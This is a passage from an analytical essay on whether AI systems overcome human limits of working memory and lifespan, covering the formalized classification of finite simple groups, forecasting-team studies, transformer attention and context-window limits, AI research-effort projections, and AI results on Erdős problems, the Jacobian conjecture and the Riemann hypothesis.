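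In October 2026, Axiom, a company that develops AI for mathematics, completed such a check for the entire classification. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43 million lines of code in 24 days. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), nobody had read the whole proof before, and the agents found 34 major logical discrepancies in it. The most serious was in Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which relied on a claim that is false for at least one group. The error had gone uncorrected for 40 years. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the team used an alternative route to the theorem. To repair the proof, the team worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had both worked on the classification for many years, and drew on a theory that Solomon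 had published in 1976.

It isn't surprising that errors survived. If each of 500 articles had a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance that all of them were sound would be less than 1 per cent. But the errors did surprisingly little harm, since the list and the Unbalanced Group Theorem were both right. Mathematicians who knew the subject well seem to have judged reliably what was true, even where the written argument failed.

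The case therefore counts against the strong version of premise 3, that people can't find patterns too large for one mind, but it supports the weaker claim that they find them slowly. The work took decades, closing a known gap took another 21 years, and an error went unnoticed for 40. However, the comparison with Axiom's 24 days overstates the machines' advantage, because they were following a proof that people had already found.

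### What sharing information adds to a forecast

A forecasting tournament can be used to measure the benefit of communication, because the organisers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament, in which participants gave probabilities for 199 political events over two years, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Teams of up to 25 members in the first year and up to 15 in the second exchanged news articles, arguments and criticism on a website.

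The researchers scored each forecast by its Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. For each possible outcome, they took the difference between the forecast probability and 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, squared it and added up the results. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens, and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions gives a score of 0.5.

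The scores below are from the second year and cover questions that stayed open for at least a month. The individuals and ordinary teams in the table had completed brief training in probability.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Teams of the previous year's best forecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

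Teamwork made little difference at first, when nobody knew much, but improved the score by 0.08 in the last week. On a yes-or-no question, that is roughly the difference between giving the correct answer a 65 per cent chance and a 72 per cent chance. Among people without the training, teamwork improved the last week's score by 0.10. Sotala, who uses these results, correctly gives a range of 0.05 to 0.10 for the end of the first year, but his range for the end of the second year, 0.02 to 0.08, comes from the first week of each question.

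In the first year, another set of participants worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed. Among those with probability training, this improved the score in the last week from 0.29 to 0.23, while teams reached 0.19. In the other two groups, seeing the distribution improved the score by only 0.01, while working in a team improved it by 0.05 in one group and 0.09 in the other. So seeing other people's forecasts was sometimes useful on its own, but discussion usually added more.

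Sharing information may account for only part of the improvement. Team members also received extra training in how to weigh evidence and criticise one another constructively, and working with others may have made them try harder. The bottom row of the table doesn't show how much each of these contributed, because it combines the effects of teamwork with those of choosing the most accurate 2 per cent of forecasters.

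Sotala suspects that teams could have gained more. Each member had to read much of the same material, and they could share what they learned only as fast as they could write and read. He expects an AI to avoid this duplication, though the tournament didn't test whether one would. Mellers and colleagues also cite earlier research that found human teams tend not to seek out information that only one member has, even though this is the information they most need to share.

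### Problems that divide and problems that don't

The mathematicians who classified the simple groups could divide the work because each part had a result they could state briefly and use without repeating the proof. Writing and teamwork help most with patterns that can be divided this way, however many parts there are. They help less when the parts make no sense separately, as with the switches in the stairwell, or when the people who know the parts can't describe them.

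Computer programs already handle many of the patterns that don't divide well among people. Sotala says some simulations include thousands or tens of thousands of variables. When people don't know how the variables affect one another, a program can sometimes learn it from examples. Towell's main evidence that tools are not enough is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shape of a protein from the interactions of all its parts. People had failed to do this for decades, even with supercomputers. But people built AlphaFold and trained it on protein structures that laboratories had measured, so it is also an example of people using a tool to get past a limit of the mind.

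The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that computers can make discoveries that people lack the endurance, speed or calculating power to make, but only in closed domains, where the rules are fixed or someone has already cleaned the data. In the 1980s, admirers of a program called BACON said it had rediscovered Kepler's laws. Collins objects that BACON worked from data that already fitted the laws, whereas the original discovery required someone to decide which observations to trust. Such programs make up for a small working memory only after people have worked out what to measure and which results to believe.

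## What AI systems have in place of human memory and lifespan

Premise 4 is about a mind without the human limits on memory and lifespan. People often treat today's AI systems as early versions of such a mind, because these systems are trained on more text than anyone could read and can take in several books at once. But they also have limits, some of them surprisingly like our own.

### Weights and context

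A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and most AI agents, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a huge set of numbers that developers adjust during training to improve the predictions. Its context window holds the text it is working on. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines the window in *Context windows* as everything the model can refer to while producing a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. The weights are more like long-term memory.

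Developers measure context windows in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The leading models of late 2026 can hold about a million. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1 million, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, and AI Toolbox (2026) lists 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On recent Claude models, a million tokens is about 555,000 words, according to Morph's *Claude Context Window Size (2026)*. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 37 hours to read that many. The largest input GPT-6 Astra accepts is 922,000 tokens, which costs about $18 at OpenAI's listed price.

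OpenAI's page also gives the model's knowledge cutoff, 30 April 2026, but not the amount of text in its training data. That amount is certainly far more than the 1.1 billion words a person could read in 50 years. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, even the best models of early 2023 had more general knowledge than any living person.

The difference between weights and context matters for discoveries like Don Swanson's, which connected papers on fish oil with papers on Raynaud's syndrome, two sets that hardly ever cited each other. A million-token window holds about 111 articles of 5,000 words each, so a model would need about 32,000 windows to read everything published in 2024. If it sorted the articles at random, a given paper on fish oil would have only about a 1 in 32,000 chance of sharing a window with a given paper on Raynaud's syndrome. Training on both papers would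 leave traces of both in the same weights, but a model can learn two facts without ever connecting them in its output.

### How attention relates tokens

Nearly all language models are transformers, which relate tokens to one another through an operation called attention. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and computes three more lists from it, called the query, the key and the value. To compare two tokens, it multiplies the entries of one token's query by the matching entries of the other's key and adds up the results to get a score. A function called softmax turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The token's new representation is the weighted average of the values.

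Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, write the whole operation as

*f*(*X*) = softmax(*XQK*ᵀ*X*ᵀ) *XV*

where *X* has one row for each token, and *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of numbers learned in training that produce the queries, keys and values.

In the sentence "The cup broke when it fell", suppose that "it" has a score of 3 with "cup", 1 with "broke" and 0 with "when", ignoring the other words. Raising *e* to these powers gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The new representation of "it" therefore comes mostly from "cup", which is how a model can register what the pronoun refers to.

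A language model compares each token with every earlier one. For *N* tokens that makes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 500 billion for a million tokens. Each layer of the model repeats these comparisons in many attention heads, which are units that work in parallel and can pick out different relations. Nobody could consider even a hundred pairs at once, so attention goes well beyond human working memory in the number of pairs it covers, although each comparison involves only two tokens.

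### From pairs to triples

Sanford and colleagues studied how much this restriction matters. In one of their tasks, the model receives a list of *N* whole numbers and must determine whether each one can be added to another number in the list to give a multiple of a fixed number *M*. If *M* is 100 and the list is 12, 88, 30, 45, 25, the answer is yes for 12 and 88 and no for the rest. In a harder version, the model must find two other numbers that can be added to each number to give a multiple of *M*, as 45 and 25 can for 30.

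Sanford and colleagues proved that a single attention unit can solve the first task, even for long lists. The number 12 can be paired only with 88, so its query can be set to give the highest score to 88. In the second task, 30 has no fixed partner. It goes with 45 only if the list also contains 25, and with 50 only if the list also contains 20. They proved that a single layer of attention can't solve this task unless the number of heads, or the size of the lists of numbers they work with, grows rapidly with *N*. This holds even if the model has unlimited power to process each token separately.

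Real models have many layers, so they can combine information about two tokens in one layer and add a third in the next. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that even this isn't enough to find triples efficiently in general. They also showed that an ordinary transformer can find triples if it has a hint about which tokens belong together, or if matching tokens are always close to each other. They think most practical problems with sequences contain such hints. For example, a model can probably identify the subject, verb and object of a sentence from relations between pairs of words and clues from the words themselves.

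Developers could instead build attention that compares three tokens at a time. Sanford and colleagues proved that one such unit would solve the second task, but a million tokens form about 167,000 trillion triples. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes the amount of computation required as a major bottleneck, though it also cites a much faster algorithm.

These results concern what a model can detect in one pass through its layers. A model can also write out intermediate steps, and OpenAI lists code execution among GPT-6 Astra's tools. A short program would solve the second task for any list of reasonable length. Like the people in Halford's experiment with bar charts, a model may be able to calculate far more than it can detect at once. But to write the program, it needs some reason to check for triples.

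### Confusing similar items

A model can have a text in its context window and still fail to use it properly. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows, a problem known as context rot. In a common test called MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. The software company Unblocked reports that with eight such requests in a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 76 per cent and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 18.5 per cent. It reports that leading models score about 90 per cent when there is only one item to find. Newer models have since replaced both Claude models at the frontier.

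Besides distance, repeated updates make it harder for models to retrieve the right information. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque" and "tools: hammer", in which each of 46 categories received between 3 and 400 successive values. At the end, the model had to give the latest value in every category, much as a nurse reads the last blood pressure on a chart. Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The largest models still did fairly well at 400 updates, but nearly all of those in the next size group fell to zero accuracy. At first, most errors were earlier values from the same category. Telling the models to disregard those values hardly helped.

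Wang and Sun separated interference from length by keeping the text the same length and varying how many categories the model had to report. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but right less than 5 per cent of the time with all 46. Among 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better (*p* = 0.005), but those with longer context windows did not (*p* = 0.89). *Learning to Forget* (2026), which builds on this test, distinguishes the ability to use information from the length of the window.

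This supports Sotala's warning that extra computer memory would not by itself enlarge a simulated brain's working memory. He suggests that differences in capacity between people may depend on how their brain networks are organised, which would make capacity more a matter of software than of hardware. A longer context window gives a model more material to work with, but the model may still confuse one item with another.

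Psychologists often test human working memory with the *n*-back task, in which people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. People do much worse as *N* grows, and they often fall for lures, which are letters that match one a nearby but wrong number of places back. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 open models on this task. Each series had 24 letters, and the model could see all of them, along with the correct answers to earlier items.

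Gong scored the models by *d*′, which measures how well they distinguish matches from other letters and is zero for guessing. The percentages below show the accuracy a model with that *d*′ would have if half the letters matched and it favoured neither answer.

| *N* | Median *d*′ | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 68% |
| 6 | 0.52 | 60% |

At *N* = 2, the models wrongly accepted a median of 79 per cent of the lures one place away from the right position, compared with 4 per cent of other non-matching letters.

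A model might make such mistakes because its attention is too blurred to pick out the right letter, or because it picks out the right letter but mixes it up with others. Gong found strong evidence for the second explanation. When the models missed a match, the most important attention heads had usually given the right position at least as much weight as its neighbours. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity distinguished true matches from lures almost perfectly, though the models' own answers barely did. Sharpening the attention raised *d*′ by only about 0.05. Removing half of the information identifying the other letters raised it by a median of 0.60 and improved 42 of 43 combinations of model and *N*. The largest model's score at *N* = 3 rose from 1.60 to 3.38.

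This resembles Oberauer's account of human memory, in which people remember the words in a list but lose track of where each one belongs. The match is probably not exact, because people can also forget the items themselves, whereas the models never lose the letters. Gong's largest model had 14 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models, and it had to answer immediately. Most of the models that Wang and Sun tested also answered without reasoning first. A current model that can run code could do either task perfectly with a short program. These experiments also measure how well a model retrieves one item among many similar ones, whereas Halford's measured how many variables a person could relate to one another. The results therefore don't give a machine equivalent of the human limit of four.

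A small working memory may have helped people. In Eppe and Oudeyer (2021), *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche*, the AI researcher Pierre-Yves Oudeyer points out that some other primates remember the positions of numbers flashed on a screen better than people do. He finds plausible the primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa's proposal that this weakness encouraged people to develop language and other tools for thinking, though he admits that the idea is not yet precise. Even if it is right, it gives little reason to keep machines' memories small, because a language model learns those tools from text people have written and doesn't have to invent them.

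### Why training misses large parities

Large parities, rules like the one for the stairwell light, are hard for neural networks as well as for people. A network learns by gradient descent. After each batch of examples, the training program works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and changes the weight accordingly. This works when a partly correct rule gives partly correct answers, as it does with the man's four headache triggers, but knowing only part of a parity doesn't help predict the answer.

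If we write each switch as +1 or −1, the light is the product of the switches that matter. The training program can learn about the rule only through the correlation between the light and some function *g* of the switches, where *g* depends on the network's current weights. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so if *g* has an average square of 1, its squared correlations with all possible parities add up to at most 1.

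Suppose 12 of 100 independent switches matter. There are about 1,050 trillion possible sets of 12, so the average squared correlation is at most 1 in 1,050 trillion, and a typical correlation is no more than about 0.00000003. Distinguishing a correlation of *c* from chance takes roughly 1/*c*² observations, which here is about 1,050 trillion, or one for each possible set. At the start, training therefore does little better than trying the sets one by one.

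The data may still contain enough information. Sanford and colleagues cite proofs that transformers can learn parities of a few variables, judged by the number of examples required. These proofs do not show that gradient descent will find the right weights in a reasonable time. A model could avoid this difficulty by writing a program to do the algebra, if the observations contained no errors. But it would first have to generate the hypothesis that the pattern is a parity, and training on the data would give it almost no clue.

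### Copies, notes and long runs

A model's weights are a computer file, so they don't age, and a developer can run many copies at once. The developer trains the model once, and every copy starts with everything the model learned, whereas each of Jones's inventors had to be educated from scratch.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, cites estimates that a person's lifetime of learning uses about 10²⁴ calculations and that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, or about 20 times as many. The paper estimates very roughly that language models learn 100,000 times less efficiently than people. This figure assumes that a model would need about 10²⁹ calculations to become as capable as a person, which nobody has established. A developer can tolerate poor efficiency more easily than a person could, because thousands of copies of a model can benefit from the same training.

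Copies can also work together. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of other agents, sometimes more than a thousand. A thousand agents working for 80 hours put in as many hours as a person does in a 40-year career. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which adds up to roughly a century of nonstop work.

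However, hours spread across many agents are not equivalent to one long life, because agents mostly share what they find by writing messages and files, as people do, though much faster. Sotala imagined an AI that would pursue several lines of inquiry at once, with each adding what it learned to a shared memory that the others could use immediately. Another stream of attention would supervise them and decide which should get more resources. Today's teams of agents have supervisors, but one agent's discoveries do not change the weights that the others use.

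Most models stop learning when their training ends, so anything that happens later has to go into the context window. A mathematician who spends a year on a problem comes to see it differently, because practice has joined many of its parts into chunks. A model that spends a week on the same problem has the same weights at the end as at the beginning, so it would have to start again if the notes it made were deleted.

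Developers have found partial substitutes for human memory. When a conversation outgrows the context window, Anthropic's software can replace the earlier parts with a summary, which saves space but may omit a detail that matters later. The software described in *Context windows* also removes a model's earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message, keeping only what the model wrote in its replies. Models can also save notes in files, though some benefit from this more than others. In tests with the card game Slay the Spire, Anthropic found that access to such files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's.

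The developer can also add the results of past work to the training data for a new version. Every copy of that version then starts with those lessons, whereas human students must each learn them separately. But this happens only when the developer trains again, and a discovery that needs years of growing familiarity with a problem might depend on learning during the work itself.

### How fast AI research effort could grow

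If the trends they reported in 2025 continue, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow at least 25-fold a year once it matches human research effort, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. They measure AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, it would take to match the contribution of all the AI systems in operation.

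The figure of 25 comes from two trends. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the hardware available for running models was growing by about 2.5 times a year. Together, these allow 25 times as many copies each year. The fall in cost was similar to the yearly gain in training, which was more than tenfold because computing power was growing by about 4.5 times a year and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about 3 times a year.

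This calculation assumes that developers use all the progress to run more copies of equally capable models, that the share of computing power devoted to research stays constant, and that twice as many copies do twice as much research. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 25 cautious, because developers could instead run fewer but more capable models. They also expect growth in computing power to run into physical limits, so they give two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human research effort.

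| Yearly growth | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5× | 5× |
| Computing power for running models | 2× | 2.5× |
| AI research effort | 5× | 25× |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million× | 100 trillion× |

In the aggressive scenario, AI systems improve their own software, and each improvement makes the next one easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that such a feedback loop would speed up progress.

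They expect ten million times the research effort to yield less than ten million times the progress. They estimate that 100 times as many researchers would speed up research only about 30-fold, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Later discoveries also take more effort than earlier ones. With both adjustments, they calculate that a century of progress in ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Growth in the conservative scenario far exceeds this and would produce more than three centuries of progress.

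MacAskill and Moorhouse measure effort in human equivalents, so their main estimate concerns how much work AI systems could do, not whether any of them could grasp a relation among more variables than a person can. The estimate also depends on how much research can be done in parallel. In a footnote, they try a different model, in which extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do until the next experiment finishes. In that model, ten million times the effort makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast, even if discoveries don't get harder. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear".

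## What AI has found in mathematics

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, which had memorised most of recorded human knowledge, had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. He said that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice when two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. A language model has read far more than anyone could in a lifetime. If people miss connections like the one Don Swanson made between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome because their lives are too short, models should be making them all the time.

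In *Dwarkesh's Question*, a February 2025 post on economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's blog Marginal Revolution, the blogger recalled answering in 2023, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." The blogger was less sure by 2025, and Dwarkesh Patel said nobody had given him a good answer.

The writer Gwern Branwen suggested that models lack something like daydreaming. When people's minds wander, they sometimes notice that two memories are related. A model does nothing between requests, and its weights don't change when it solves a problem. Gwern proposed a program that would pick two concepts at random, have a model look for a non-obvious link between them, and have a second model judge whether the idea was any good. The program would save the good ideas so that it could use them in later pairs. Because nearly all pairs produce nothing useful, Gwern guessed that this might make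 a model up to 20 times as expensive to run.

A million concepts form about 500 billion pairs. If a model took one second to try each pair, a single copy would need almost 16,000 years to try them all, but 10,000 copies would need about 19 months. A large company could afford to run that many. Judging the results would be harder, especially in medicine, where each promising idea needs a trial.

A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so confirming a result doesn't require recruiting patients. It is also a little easier to tell why people missed a discovery in mathematics. Missing data or instruments are seldom the reason, although a missing theory can hold people up in much the same way. The other reasons are mostly neglect, lack of time, and patterns with too many parts to hold in mind.

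### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, which a website now collects. Some are famous, while others appear in one old paper and may have had no serious attention since.

AI's first reported successes with Erdős problems were solutions it had found in published papers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts the backlash OpenAI faced in October 2025 after some of its researchers announced these results as mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5. Finding the papers was useful, because the editor of the website that listed the problems as open didn't know about them, but the problems had already been solved.

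*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) reports a later, more systematic attempt, in which Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a Google model on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. They settled 13. The model found existing solutions to eight and produced solutions that seemed new for the other five. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had remained open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The mathematician Terence Tao, who has kept a public record of AI's work on the Erdős problems, takes a similar view. He describes a core of extremely hard problems and a long tail that few people have explored, and he thinks many of the neglected ones are well suited to AI. A success rate below 2 per cent would be too low to justify a person working through all 700 problems, but it is worthwhile when each attempt costs very little.

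Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a later case, in which an amateur named Price got a solution from ChatGPT to a problem that experts had worked on. Tao says everyone had started with the same standard sequence of moves. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related parts of mathematics but that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of question. Its proof was so badly written that an expert had to work out what it meant. People had neglected this approach, though not the problem itself, and trying the formula would not have required an unusually large working memory.

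A proof that an expert admires can be very easy for a machine to find. Putera reports on LessWrong that Jared Lichtman, an expert on a problem GPT-5.4 Pro solved, thought the model's proof belonged in The Book, Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of the most elegant proofs. When Arb Research gave the model the problem ten times, it found the proof eight times.

The best-known Erdős problem that AI has settled dates from 1946, when Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat sheet. A 10-by-10 grid with neighbouring points one unit apart has 180 such pairs. If the unit is five grid steps instead, there are 268, because points three steps apart in one direction and four in the other are also five steps apart. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement has many more such pairs than a grid of this kind. He proposed an upper limit of *n*^(1 + *C*/log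 log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*, where the exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows.

In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model used a complicated high-dimensional shape to disprove the conjecture while the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* suggests why people missed the disproof. Few mathematicians were looking for a counterexample, and several experts said a proof that Erdős was right would have been much more interesting mathematically. Anyone who did look would probably have given up on such a tedious construction, since there was no sign along the way that it would work. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said models can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians" without getting overwhelmed.

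So neglect and lack of time both played a part. People might also feel overwhelmed because they have too much to keep in mind, but Tsimerman's remark could equally well describe a lack of patience. The disproof can be short, so the hard part seems to have been finding the idea. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* gives a computer-checked version of a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that no single value of *C* works for every *n*.

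People also miss things because they trust a mistake. Quanta Magazine reports that AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. One of them, Engel, said that without the AI, perhaps "we all would have died not knowing the answer". A mathematician who believed the paper had good reason to work on something else, but a company that can try a doubtful question for a few dollars loses little if the answer is no.

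### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they form 372 families of related results, and that the company had tried about 4,000 problems. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent of the problems. Dent's (2026) *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

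Each result took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of computing on average. If the model also spent three hours on each problem it failed to solve, the whole project took 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each success. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need six years to work 12,000 hours. OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding solutions to ten problems of substantial interest to specialists would have cost about $2,000 at the company's listed prices, or $200 each.

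These discoveries took the machine little work to find, and the same may have been true for people. Testing that would mean paying experts to spend about 30 hours on each of the same 4,000 problems, which nobody has done.

A February 2026 test called First Proof shows that AI models can solve some of the problems that come up in mathematicians' ordinary research. Eleven mathematicians contributed ten unpublished problems from their own work, and Harvey (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* that OpenAI solved five of them. The mathematicians had already solved all ten, so none of the problems was beyond people.

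The October release also had failures. OpenAI published nothing for about 3,600 of the problems. A failure after one prompt is weak evidence that a problem is hard, since a model might succeed with more time or a better prompt.

The 2023 quip that nobody had asked the models now looks partly right, since OpenAI got hundreds of results largely by asking. But people had been asking earlier models for years without much success, so the models must also have improved. These results don't quite answer Patel, who wanted to know why models hadn't noticed new connections by themselves, because in most cases people had already stated the question, often decades earlier. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) in June that models still didn't understand why they were working on a problem. He said he was solving problems as part of a broader programme, but "these models don't have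 broader agendas".

### The Jacobian conjecture

In 2026, an AI model also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The conjecture is about polynomial rules, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such rule turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another polynomial rule undoes it by turning (*x*, *y*) into (*x* − *y*², *y*).

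The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a polynomial rule undoes the original one.

One exception is enough to disprove this. To check a proposed exception, someone can multiply out the determinant to confirm that it is constant, and then find two different inputs that give the same output. No rule could recover the input from that output. Finding an exception is much harder. Three polynomials in three variables, each of degree up to seven, have 360 coefficients in total. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² possible rules, far too many for any computer to try, so a successful search needs ideas about where to look.

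Neglect is an unlikely explanation, because mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for decades and published several proofs that turned out to be wrong. Those trying to prove it were not looking for an exception, though. Tao used AI to help him understand the solution, so it was not immediately clear even to an expert. But this doesn't show that the solution has too many parts for a person to hold in mind, since an unfamiliar idea can be just as puzzling.

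### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the prime numbers. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to any number. There are 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error stays small however far one counts.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …. Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and study the points where it equals zero. According to the hypothesis, all of these zeros, except some that are easy to find, have a real part of exactly ½. The further a zero's real part is from ½, the larger the errors in the prime formula can be.

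AI's first serious attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis failed. In August 2026, Anthropic asked Claude for a proof. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work, with 60 subordinate agents checking them. It did prove that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros have the right real part, an improvement on the previous limit. The mathematician James Maynard said there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis, because even a proof for 100 per cent of the zeros would allow rare exceptions among infinitely many. Nobody had asked for the result, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product, so it is fairly close to what Patel had in mind.

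OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in which the real parts of all the zeros are below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Maksym Radziwiłł as saying that most of the consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this one. The model found hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new ones. Alexander Dunn called the result "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

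This is the clearest mathematical counterpart to Swanson's discovery. Specialists already had the pieces, but nobody had put them together. However, people had not been missing this particular proof since 1859, because nobody could have found it before Radziwiłł and Dunn pioneered some of the techniques it uses. A problem can therefore have been open for much longer than people have had the techniques to solve it.

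On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the organisations responsible for Lean and its main mathematics library confirmed the proof after running several checking programs.

Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. It is one of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that forecasters with strong track records had given only a 10 per cent chance that another of these problems would be solved by the end of the year. Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, and in October he suggested that people and AI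 might get there around 2050. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics.

Of the results so far, this one has the best claim to be a discovery with too many parts for a person. The Lean version has 17 million lines. An ordinary written version would run to 60,000 pages, which would take about 24 years to read at ten pages every working day. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

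But the length may be misleading. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first gave the length as 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking. He had made the Lean version long partly for fun, and he expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. Lean proofs are also generally long because they spell out steps and background that a human author would take for granted. Claude's Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s takes little more than a hundred pages, which build on other people's work.

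A person may have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo worked on it for more than a decade and had shown a draft to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. The draft is about 900 pages long, and mathematicians are still working through it. If the proof is correct, it shows that one person could prove the hypothesis within a lifetime, but an error wouldn't show that this is impossible, since someone may yet find a short proof.

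A proof that has to be long can still have a low interaction order. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, divides into theorems that people can use one at a time. Nobody yet knows whether the Riemann proof divides as neatly. Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. If he is right, Claude's main advantage was how much it could search. But Zador says he is not a mathematician, and his analysis of the proof was automated.

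In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that proofs like this achieve very little, because a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. They therefore see no threat to mathematics in AI's results. Their objection is a good reason to want a better proof, but it matters less for effective superintelligence. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results by assuming the hypothesis is true. All of those results now hold, whether or not anyone understands why.

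Tao has proposed that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. Digesting the proof should also help settle why people missed it. Working memory will look like a minor obstacle if mathematicians can reduce the 60,000 pages to a few hundred built around two or three new connections, but the case that it was a major one will be much stronger if they try for years and can't.

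### Eleven careers in 88 hours

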